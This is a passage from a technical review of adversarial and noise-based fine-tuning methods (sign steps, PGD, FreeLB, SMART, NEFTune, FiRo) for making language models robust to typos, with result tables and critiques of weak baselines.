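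The methods differ on one Banking77 question, "How do I re-add a card to the app?" The model trained with sign steps classified it correctly. It was also right when Cohen and colleagues shortened the question to "How do I re-add?" and when they deleted two letters, while the ordinary model got both versions wrong. The sign-step model failed when they inserted digits or changed the capitals. SDBN-h got all of these right. The failure on capitals is surprising because Cohen and colleagues say that changing a word's case usually leaves it as one token. That may not hold for "caRd" in a tokenizer that distinguishes capitals.

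### Word errors and the method of fine-tuning

Sign steps did better with word errors on Banking77, raising accuracy by 3 to 8 points when each question contained one alteration. When Cohen and colleagues increased the number of alterations from one to five, the advantage over ordinary training stayed about the same. If the training reduced the harm from each error, the advantage should have grown, so it seems more likely that the training improved the classifier overall.

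The next table supports the same conclusion. It shows the gain, in points, from using sign steps with four methods of fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3 on a small part of Banking77. LoRA trains small added matrices, adapters are small added layers, and BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds.

| Test questions | LoRA | BitFit | Adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
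| Clean | +23.6 | +16.0 | +13.3 | +1.3 |
| Words replaced | +18.8 | +11.2 | +9.4 | +0.9 |
| Words deleted | +18.7 | +12.8 | +9.8 | +0.5 |
| Words swapped | +17.1 | +11.3 | +6.2 | +0.8 |
| Average | +19.6 | +12.8 | +9.7 | +0.9 |

In all twelve cases, the training method raised accuracy less on noisy text than on clean text, so the gap between the two widened. The gradient argument implies that it should have narrowed. Some widening is expected when clean accuracy rises this much, because a more accurate model has more correct answers that noise can turn wrong. The models may still have kept a larger share of their clean accuracy on noisy text, but the gains alone aren't enough to tell.

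Cohen and colleagues think the training works better with LoRA because LoRA can change only a small part of the model, which may focus the adversarial signal. They suggest that full fine-tuning is more likely to overfit the perturbed examples.

### Was LoRA undertrained?

A simpler explanation is that the LoRA baseline hadn't finished learning the task. A 23.6-point gain on clean text from such a tiny perturbation suggests that the baseline was weak, and several comparisons support this.

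Casanueva and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT-large on 770 Banking77 questions and reached 83.4%. When they kept BERT fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output, they reached 67.6%. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with the smaller BERT-base, LoRA reached only 66.4% with about 1,000 questions. Model size accounts for some of the difference. Casanueva and colleagues also used the same number of questions for every category and trained the full model for 50 epochs, while Cohen and colleagues trained for 13 to 23.

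Changing the fine-tuning method helped more than the perturbation did. With the same 1,000 questions, adapters with ordinary training scored 78.3%, compared with 72.9% for LoRA with sign steps.

Less training data also means fewer weight updates per epoch. With a batch size of 32, an epoch takes about 313 updates on the full Banking77 training set and 16 on 5% of it. The table compares LoRA's accuracy on Banking77 with its accuracy on IMDB film reviews, where the model has to learn only two categories.

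| Share of training data | Banking77, ordinary | Banking77, sign steps | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, sign steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.6 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 82.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| 10% | 66.4 | 72.9 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 43.3 | 84.6 | 85.2 |

On IMDB, LoRA already scored 84.6% with the smallest training set, and sign steps added about half a point at every size. On Banking77, the gain grew as the baseline got worse. The BLESS result is consistent with this pattern. With the same kind of model, LoRA and 1,000 examples, ordinary training reached 89.8%, and sign steps added 0.02 points on clean text. Cohen and colleagues take the larger gains with less data as evidence that adversarial training is most useful when data is scarce, but less data also meant fewer updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

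The learning rate Cohen and colleagues used, 0.0001, may also have been too low. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in very short runs. A common rate for fully fine-tuning BERT is 0.00002, so LoRA might have needed about 0.0002. The company's experiments used Llama and Qwen models, so this is only a rough guide.

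Weak LoRA baselines are a wider problem. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned plain LoRA and nine variants separately, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by 64.1% to 52.8% on the GSM8K mathematics problems at a learning rate of 0.000001, but with better rates plain LoRA scored higher than most variants. These comparisons don't involve adversarial training, but they show that a poor learning rate can give a variant an 11-point lead over plain LoRA.

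Undertraining alone doesn't explain why the perturbation helped. The sign step is only about 0.2% as long as a BERT embedding, so it's hard to see how it could speed up learning so much. Repeating the experiment with enough epochs and a separately tuned learning rate for each method would show how much of the 19.6-point gain remains.

Cohen and colleagues also tested models on unfamiliar kinds of text. They trained one model on 270 sentences in Egyptian Arabic and tested it on other dialects. They trained a second to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 77 examples from fiction, and tested it on a different genre. Sign steps did better than ordinary LoRA both times. But an undertrained baseline is again a serious possibility, because 77 examples make only three batches per epoch.

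### Models that write their answers

Results for text generation are mixed. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models with LoRA on 200 examples each. SQuAD contains questions about passages, and its exact-match score counts only exact answers. TweetQA contains questions about tweets, and its F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. FreeLB and SMART are adversarial methods that perturb embeddings, while EDA makes random word-level edits to the training text.

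| Training | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, swapped words | SQuAD, sound-alikes | TweetQA, clean | TweetQA, deleted letters | TweetQA, deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9 | 32.4 | 47.3 | 68.1 | 51.6 | 56.1 |
| Random noise (NEFTune) | 59.7 | 32.7 | 48.1 | 69.3 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| EDA | 58.9 | 32.4 | 48.0 | 70.0 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| FreeLB | 57.0 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 76.6 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| SMART | 52.6 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 66.7 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
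| Variants written by GPT-5.2 (SDBN-p) | 59.8 | 35.1 | 52.2 | 80.8 | 65.6 | 64.2 |

SMART did worse than ordinary training in every column. FreeLB did worse on SQuAD but gained 8.5 points on clean TweetQA questions and 9.0 on questions with deleted letters. The data or the scoring may matter more to this difference than model size. The SQuAD model had one billion parameters and the TweetQA model seven billion, but FreeLB also lowered the clean SQuAD score of another seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 58.0 to 53.9. It raised that model's score on keyboard typos slightly, from 47.4 to 49.3.

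Cohen and colleagues say their one-step method was less effective for generation, but they report no score for it on a model that writes text. Their supporting results come from DeBERTa-v3 on SQuAD, where sign steps raised exact match by 2.8 points on clean text, 2.5 with deleted letters and 2.4 with deleted words. DeBERTa-v3 normally answers such questions by marking the start and end of the answer in the passage, which is closer to slot filling than to generating text.

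SDBN-p, the last row, replaces the perturbation with altered text. GPT-5.2 writes several versions of each training example that keep its meaning but should be harder for the model. One version turned "campus" into "camtpus" and "year was" into "yea waIs". The program runs the model on every version and trains it on the one with the highest loss. The program doesn't choose by gradient, because changes this large make the first-order estimate unreliable.

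The method had the best scores in the table, and it did much better still on Qwen-2.5-7B. That model's score rose from 58.0 to 72.8 on clean SQuAD questions and from 47.4 to 69.0 on questions with keyboard typos. The gap between clean and mistyped questions shrank from 10.6 to 3.8 points, so this model did become less sensitive to typos.

But SDBN-p also had far more text to learn from. In each of 16 epochs on TweetQA, GPT-5.2 wrote ten new versions of each of the 200 examples, or about 32,000 in total, while EDA made one altered copy per example. Training on randomly chosen GPT-5.2 versions would show whether picking the hardest one matters.

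### Random noise from NEFTune

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the embeddings and needs no extra pass. It draws each entry of the noise between −1 and 1, then multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries in each token's embedding, and α sets the strength. The noise for the whole text then has a length of about α/√3, or 2.9 when α is 5.

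NEFTune is a training method meant to improve chat answers. After LLaMA-2-7B was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, GPT-4 rated its answers better than an older model's 29.8% of the time with ordinary training and 64.7% with NEFTune. Scores on standard multiple-choice tests stayed about the same.

Less overfitting probably explains part of this. The noisy model had a higher loss on its own training data but a slightly lower loss on a different instruction set. Its answers were also longer, which GPT-4 tends to rate higher, though Jain and colleagues argue that length can't explain the whole gain. With QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the main model to save memory, the Alpaca gain was much smaller, from 26.7% to at most 31.4%, with ChatGPT as the judge.

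NEFTune's results on noisy text are less impressive. On TweetQA, it gained 3.6 points when letters were deleted but lost 1.8 when words were deleted. Cohen and colleagues found that sign steps beat NEFTune on Banking77, which supports their argument that random noise like NEFTune's rarely points in a harmful direction. On BLESS, though, NEFTune matched or slightly beat sign steps on every type of character error.

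The two perturbations also differ greatly in size. For a BLESS pair of about six tokens, a sign step of 0.0001 per entry has a total length of about 0.007, while NEFTune noise with an α of 5 is roughly 400 times as long. Neither helped much with broken tokens, so a longer perturbation in a random direction doesn't seem to solve the problem.

### Restoring the text first

Larger models would still benefit from a remedy for typos. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that larger models kept more of their accuracy with up to 16 altered tokens but still lost some. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models and found noticeable performance drops in both small and large models. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make them more robust.

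One remedy is to correct the text before the model reads it. Nguyen and Chen (2023), in *FiRo*, describe a small program that restores each word separately. It builds a vector for the word from its first letter, its last letter and the average of the letters between, so swapping two inner letters changes nothing. It then mixes in the vectors of the two neighbouring words:

αhᵢ + ½(1 − α)(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ₊₁)

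Here hᵢ is the word's own vector, and α is a learned weight. If α is 0.8, each neighbour contributes 10%. Only the nearest neighbours count, so one misspelled word can't disturb the whole sentence.

The program compares the result with the words in a 100,000-word vocabulary that are one edit away from what the user typed. For "tabke" in "book a tabke in Boston", these include "table" and "take". The surrounding words "a" and "in" should make "table" the better match. The main model then receives the usual token for "table" instead of the broken one.

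Nguyen and Chen tested BERT with FiRo on six GLUE tasks, misspelling up to seven words per text in ways chosen to fool the model. FiRo did better in every setting than further training BERT on an equal mix of normal and adversarial examples, and it didn't require retraining BERT. FiRo also gave the best scores at every level of noise on finding names in text, a task close to slot filling.

FiRo works less well on mistakes people actually made. On about 53,000 text samples with typos from the code-sharing site GitHub, it scored an F1 of 48.7, compared with 30.2 for the best earlier spelling corrector in the test. It found only 46% of the needed corrections, and it cannot correct words more than one edit from the original or spellings such as "gr8" for "great".

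A corrector can also damage correct text. In one of Nguyen and Chen's examples, *Robust Encodings*, which maps similar words to a shared form, turned "host of Jeopardy!" into "heart of jeopardy!". On average, 91% of the words in FiRo's output matched the original clean text, compared with 68% for *Robust Encodings*. *Robust Encodings* resisted heavy attacks better than FiRo when the attacker could test edits against the whole system, but for ordinary typos, keeping the user's words intact is probably more important.

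### Noisy instructions

Researchers also train models on noisy text other than misspelled requests. *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning* (Bai, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a method that alters the task instruction but leaves the text that the model has to analyse unchanged. For example, "a task on named entity recognition, give the correct answer" becomes "a task assemble named entity recognition, give the forty answer".

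The method then perturbs the embeddings. It starts from a small random vector, shorter for more distorted instructions, and adds one gradient step scaled by its length, as in FGV. The total loss combines the loss on the noisy instruction with a weighted loss on its perturbed version. Bai and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three models with two to eight billion parameters for four kinds of task, including finding names and classifying text.

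| Model | Names (CoNLL-2003) | Relations (SciERC) | Sentiment (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, ordinary | 91.8 | 38.1 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2B, noisy instructions | 92.9 | 40.3 | 97.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ordinary | 92.6 | 42.2 | 96.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B, noisy instructions | 93.9 | 45.5 | 97.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ordinary | 92.7 | 48.8 | 97.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, noisy instructions | 93.8 | 50.7 | 98.2 |

Across eight datasets and three models, the F1 gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points and averaged 1.5. These figures use the best of six kinds of instruction noise, which makes them somewhat optimistic. The method also did better than training with FGSM, PGD or FreeLB, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the altered instructions from that of the perturbation. The gains are on ordinary test texts, so they are evidence of better task performance rather than better handling of typos.

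## Is one gradient step enough?

One step is probably enough for typos and speech-recognition errors. Extra gradient steps find perturbations that raise the loss more, but they make training several times slower, and there is little evidence that they help with accidental errors. The main danger of using a single step is that the model can learn to resist single-step perturbations but not stronger ones, which happens fairly often in image classifiers.

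### What extra steps add

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has the same aim as FGV, but instead of one long step, it takes several short ones and recalculates the gradient after each:

vₜ₊₁ = P(vₜ + α gₜ / ‖gₜ‖)

Here gₜ is the gradient at the perturbed embeddings, e + vₜ, and α is the length of each step. The projection P shortens the result to length ε if it is longer.

Suppose a perturbation (a, b) raises the loss by a + 6ab, and ε is 0.5. At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 0), so FGV moves to (0.5, 0) and the loss rises by 0.5. With α = 0.25, PGD first moves to (0.25, 0), where the gradient is (1, 1.5). The second step moves to about (0.39, 0.21), where the loss has risen by 0.87. The third step would give the perturbation a length of 0.68, so the projection shortens it to 0.5. The loss has then risen by 1.11, close to the largest possible rise of 1.12. The extra steps help here because the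 gradient changes direction along the way. If it didn't, FGV would already have found the worst perturbation.

PGD with T steps needs T + 1 backward passes per batch, compared with two for FGV.

### FreeLB, SMART and TAVAT

**FreeLB.** Each backward pass in PGD could also produce gradients for the weights at almost no extra cost, but PGD uses only those from the last pass. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to use all of them. It minimizes the average loss over K perturbations,

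(1/K) × [L(e + v₀) + … + L(e + vₖ₋₁)]

where v₀ is random and each later perturbation is one PGD step further on. The program adds up the weight gradients from the K passes and then updates the weights once. With K = 1, FreeLB would train only on the random starting point, so it needs at least two passes to use the input gradient at all.

**SMART.** Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, penalize changes in the model's prediction. They minimize

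L(e) + λ × max D(f(e + v), f(e))

where f gives the output probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence added up in both directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is virtual adversarial training applied to fine-tuning. A second penalty discourages updates that move the predictions far from those of a running average of earlier weights. The method allows any number of gradient steps, but Jiang and colleagues used one. They limited the change to each entry to 0.00001 and took a step up to 100 times longer before projecting it back. Every entry whose gradient is more than about 2% of the largest therefore ends at the limit, much as in a sign step.

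In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used a similar penalty in pretraining as well. They accepted that more steps would approximate the worst case better, but they too used one step throughout to save time.

*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2021) adds a second perturbation u to FreeLB's objective, so each term becomes L(e + vₜ + uₜ). The perturbation v has one limit for the whole text, while u has a separate part for each token. A table stores the latest perturbation for every item in the vocabulary, so the part for "Boston" starts where the last batch containing "Boston" left it. *TAVAT* also scales each token's part by its length relative to the longest in the text, which lets important words move further than unimportant ones. For example, if "Boston" has the longest part, at 0.2, and the part for "a" has length 0.05, *TAVAT* multiplies the part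 for "a" by a quarter.

The next table gives scores on GLUE development data with RoBERTa-large. MNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another, and CoLA tests grammar.

| Training | Gradient steps | MNLI | RTE | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 90.2 | 86.6 | 68.0 |
| PGD | Several | 90.5 | 87.4 | 69.7 |
| FreeLB | Several | 90.6 | 88.1 | 71.1 |
| SMART | One | 91.1 | 92.0 | 70.6 |

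With a single step, SMART did best on two of the three tasks, so the choice of loss seems to matter more than the number of steps. Jiang and colleagues also list SMART ahead of FreeLB on the paraphrase task MRPC, but they compare SMART's F1 score of 92.1 with a FreeLB score of 91.4 that Zhu and colleagues label as accuracy. SMART's accuracy was 89.2.

Some of the larger gains have little to do with perturbations. With the smaller BERT-base, ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.5 on RTE and SMART scored 71.2, but SMART still scored 70.8 without its perturbation penalty. Li and Qiu report the same 63.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, 70.0 for FreeLB and 74.0 for TAVAT. They also scored 70.0 with ordinary fine-tuning on RTE after adding the table of perturbations learned on CoLA to BERT's embeddings. The baseline was probably weak, since such different changes all add six or seven points.

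Finding names in text is the closest of these tasks to slot filling, and the training methods scored almost the same on it. On the CoNLL-2003 dataset, F1 was 95.2 with ordinary training, 94.9 with FreeLB and 95.4 with TAVAT.

### More epochs instead of more steps

The best direct evidence for a single step comes from Yang, Liu and He (2025), in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*. They calculated one-step and multi-step perturbations for 1,000 film reviews and compared the signs of the entries. Over 90% of the signs matched, both for an ordinary BERT model and for one trained with PGD, compared with the 50% expected for two random directions. If the entries are roughly normally distributed, 90% agreement means the perturbations have a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

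They also found that the perturbation for a given review changes slowly during training. From one epoch to the next, 77% to 97% of the signs stayed the same. Their method, Fast Adversarial Training, therefore starts each perturbation from the previous one:

1. For each entry of the embeddings, the program draws a random size and gives it the sign that the entry had in this example's perturbation from the previous epoch. With their settings, this starting perturbation has a length of about 0.03.
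2. It calculates the gradient at that point and adds a step of length 0.2 along it, as in FGV.
3. It updates the weights using only the loss on the perturbed embeddings, and stores the new perturbation for the next epoch.

With BERT-base, storing the signs for 25,000 reviews of 256 tokens each takes about 0.6 gigabytes, at one bit for each of about five billion signs.

Yang and colleagues tested the models with programs that search for edits that change a model's answer. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, BERT-Attack uses replacements suggested by a language model, and TextBugger mixes character edits with word edits. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy on IMDB film reviews.

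| Training | Epochs | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 95.0 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 48.7 |
| PGD, five steps | 10 | 95.0 | 26.3 | 21.3 | 52.3 |
| TAVAT | 10 | 95.5 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 54.1 |
| One step, random start | 30 | 94.9 | 67.3 | 49.8 | 70.4 |
| One step, previous direction | 30 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.1 | 75.0 |

The comparison between one step and PGD is fair on training time, because 30 epochs with two backward passes take about as long as 10 epochs with six. But most of the one-step method's advantage comes from the longer training. After only 10 epochs, it scored 37.8% against TextFooler, and on news articles it scored 37.1%, about the same as PGD's 37.2%. When Yang and colleagues also trained PGD for 30 epochs, it took three times as long as one step and did slightly better than one step from a random start, but slightly worse than one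 step from the previous direction.

Extra steps made almost no difference here, while extra epochs helped a lot. The comparison leaves out ordinary fine-tuning for 30 epochs, which would be a useful baseline because longer training usually makes a model more confident, and that can make it look more robust than it is. These attacks search by measuring how each edit changes the model's probabilities, and probabilities very close to 0 or 1 provide little guidance.

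The choice of model matters too. With RoBERTa, TAVAT scored 71.1% against TextBugger after the shorter training, not far below the one-step method's 76.8%.

The one-step method gave little protection against rewording. Under MAYA, an attack that also rephrases whole sentences, the ordinary BERT model had 4.3% accuracy and the one-step model had 8.8%.

### When a model learns to resist only the one step

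In catastrophic overfitting, a model still resists the one-step perturbation used in training but suddenly loses nearly all its resistance to stronger ones. This can happen because one-step training measures the loss only at the end of the step. Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 on a clean image, rises to 3 halfway along the step and falls back to 0.2 at the end. The second forward pass gives 0.2, so training has almost nothing to correct, but PGD's shorter steps would find the peak.

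Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked this failure in an image classifier trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run, with weights saved every 100 batches, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two saves, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Someone reading the usual training logs would therefore think the model was improving.

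Weak tests also miss the failure. Against a PGD attack with three small steps, accuracy rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the model. The earliest warning was a drop in the cosine of the angle between the one-step and PGD perturbations, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Checking once per epoch would usually miss this drop.

Someone using FGV could run a similar check on a few hundred validation examples by comparing the loss on the clean embeddings, the loss after one step, and the loss after ten or more PGD steps with the same ε. In catastrophic overfitting, the one-step loss falls towards the clean loss while the PGD loss jumps. The collapse Cohen and colleagues saw with large sign steps on Banking77 was a different problem, because accuracy on clean text collapsed too.

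Zhu and colleagues ran a much more thorough version of this check on RoBERTa, with 2,000 PGD steps per example. For examples that every model classified correctly, they recorded the largest rise in loss they could find nearby. On RTE, the median was 0.00051 after ordinary training, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. On CoLA, it was 0.0006 after ordinary training, 0.0128 after PGD and 0.0001 after FreeLB. So multi-step training can also leave a model more sensitive than ordinary training does.

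*SORA* (2026) lists the main remedies from image work, including starting from a random point, adapting the step length, and reusing perturbations from earlier in training. Yang and colleagues do something similar to the last of these with text. Pan keeps a running average of the weights and resets the model to it when accuracy against PGD drops. This prevented the collapse in every run, but only when combined with penalties on differences between the clean and perturbed outputs. With plain FGSM, the average drifts along with the weights and the reset fails.

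With such remedies, one-step training can nearly match PGD on images. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, PGD with averaged weights took 7,027 seconds to train and kept 50.5% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A one-step method called LIET reached 50.0% in 2,605 seconds. Plain FGSM reached only 37.3%, even with the weights from its best epoch.

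### Is fine-tuning safer than training from scratch?

Fine-tuning seems much less prone to catastrophic overfitting, at least for images. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a pretrained Swin transformer on five image datasets with FGSM and with seven-step PGD. FGSM took a quarter of the time, consistent with its needing two backward passes instead of eight. With FGSM, average accuracy against ten-step PGD was 0.39 points lower when each pixel could change by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, and 1.39 points lower when it could change by up to 8. Accuracy on clean images was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher, respectively.

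The collapse returned with larger perturbations, but fine-tuning that changed fewer weights stayed stable up to higher limits. Full fine-tuning became unstable at a perturbation limit of 12, adapters at 16 and BitFit at 24. Training only the final classifier was stable even at 32. Zhao and Bagchi also trained a different network from scratch with FGSM and a limit of 8, and it ended with almost no resistance to PGD.

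These results are encouraging for LoRA and similar methods, but they may not carry over to text. All the experiments used images, and the pretrained models had already been adversarially trained with a limit of 4. BERT and most other language models start without adversarial training, so they may be less stable. However, the one-step models of Yang and colleagues held up against attacks very different from the training perturbation, so they do not seem to have collapsed.

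### Robustness and clean accuracy

A method can make a language model more accurate on ordinary text without making it harder to attack, as an older comparison shows. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) used several methods to train BERT to classify film reviews, then tested the models with four attacks that replace words. The table shows results for four of the eight models. "Attacked text" means training on word substitutions chosen by BERT-Attack, and back-translation means translating reviews into another language and back to create new training text. Lower attack success is better.

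| Training | IMDB accuracy | IMDB attack success | MR accuracy | MR attack success | Minutes to train on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 62.0% | 79 |
| PGD on embeddings | 93.8% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 60.5% | 158 |
| Attacked text | 92.6% | 52.6% | 84.6% | 56.1% | 1,495 |
| Back-translation | 93.4% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 56.5% | 211 |

PGD on the embeddings gave the best accuracy on clean reviews but hardly changed the success of the attacks. Training on attacked text made the attacks less successful but lowered accuracy on clean reviews. The same trade-off appeared on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which the models had not trained on. After training on MR, the PGD model scored 88.2% on the Yelp reviews, the ordinary model 87.1% and the model trained on attacked text 80.4%. Back-translation did well on both measures, although it doesn't use an attack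 or a gradient.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a common explanation for such results, which is that perturbed embeddings don't resemble the edits in real text attacks. Li and Qiu's own test fits this explanation, since TAVAT raised BERT's accuracy against TextFooler only from 13.6% to 15.8%.

This explanation does not fit as easily with the large gains of Yang and colleagues, who also perturbed embeddings. The size of the perturbation may account for much of the difference. Altinisik and colleagues limited its length to 0.003, while Yang and colleagues used steps of 0.2, nearly 70 times as long. Yang and colleagues also trained for 30 epochs instead of four. One step that is long enough may help more than three steps within a very small limit.

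### From chosen attacks to accidental errors

Training can make a model much more accurate under attack but barely help users, who make typos more or less at random. Suppose each request has 200 possible typos, and in half of the requests one of them would cause a wrong answer. An attack that tries all 200 would reduce accuracy to 50%, while users who make one random typo per request would still get the right answer 99.75% of the time. Training that fixed all of these errors would double accuracy under attack and raise accuracy for users by 0.25 percentage points.

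The inference is safer in the other direction, because a model that survives an attack that tries every likely typo will also survive those typos when users make them. None of the attacks above provides that guarantee. TextFooler and BERT-Attack use correctly spelled words, and TextBugger's score combines character and word edits, so a higher score may come entirely from better resistance to the word edits. None of them imitates the errors of a speech recogniser.

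The few comparisons on text not chosen by an attack give no reason to prefer more steps. FGV and PGD both helped Huang and colleagues' parsers on only one of three datasets, and Ebrahimi and colleagues' model performed worse on shuffled words after training with 20 steps than with one. For noisy requests, trying a second value of ε is probably a better use of computing time than adding gradient steps.
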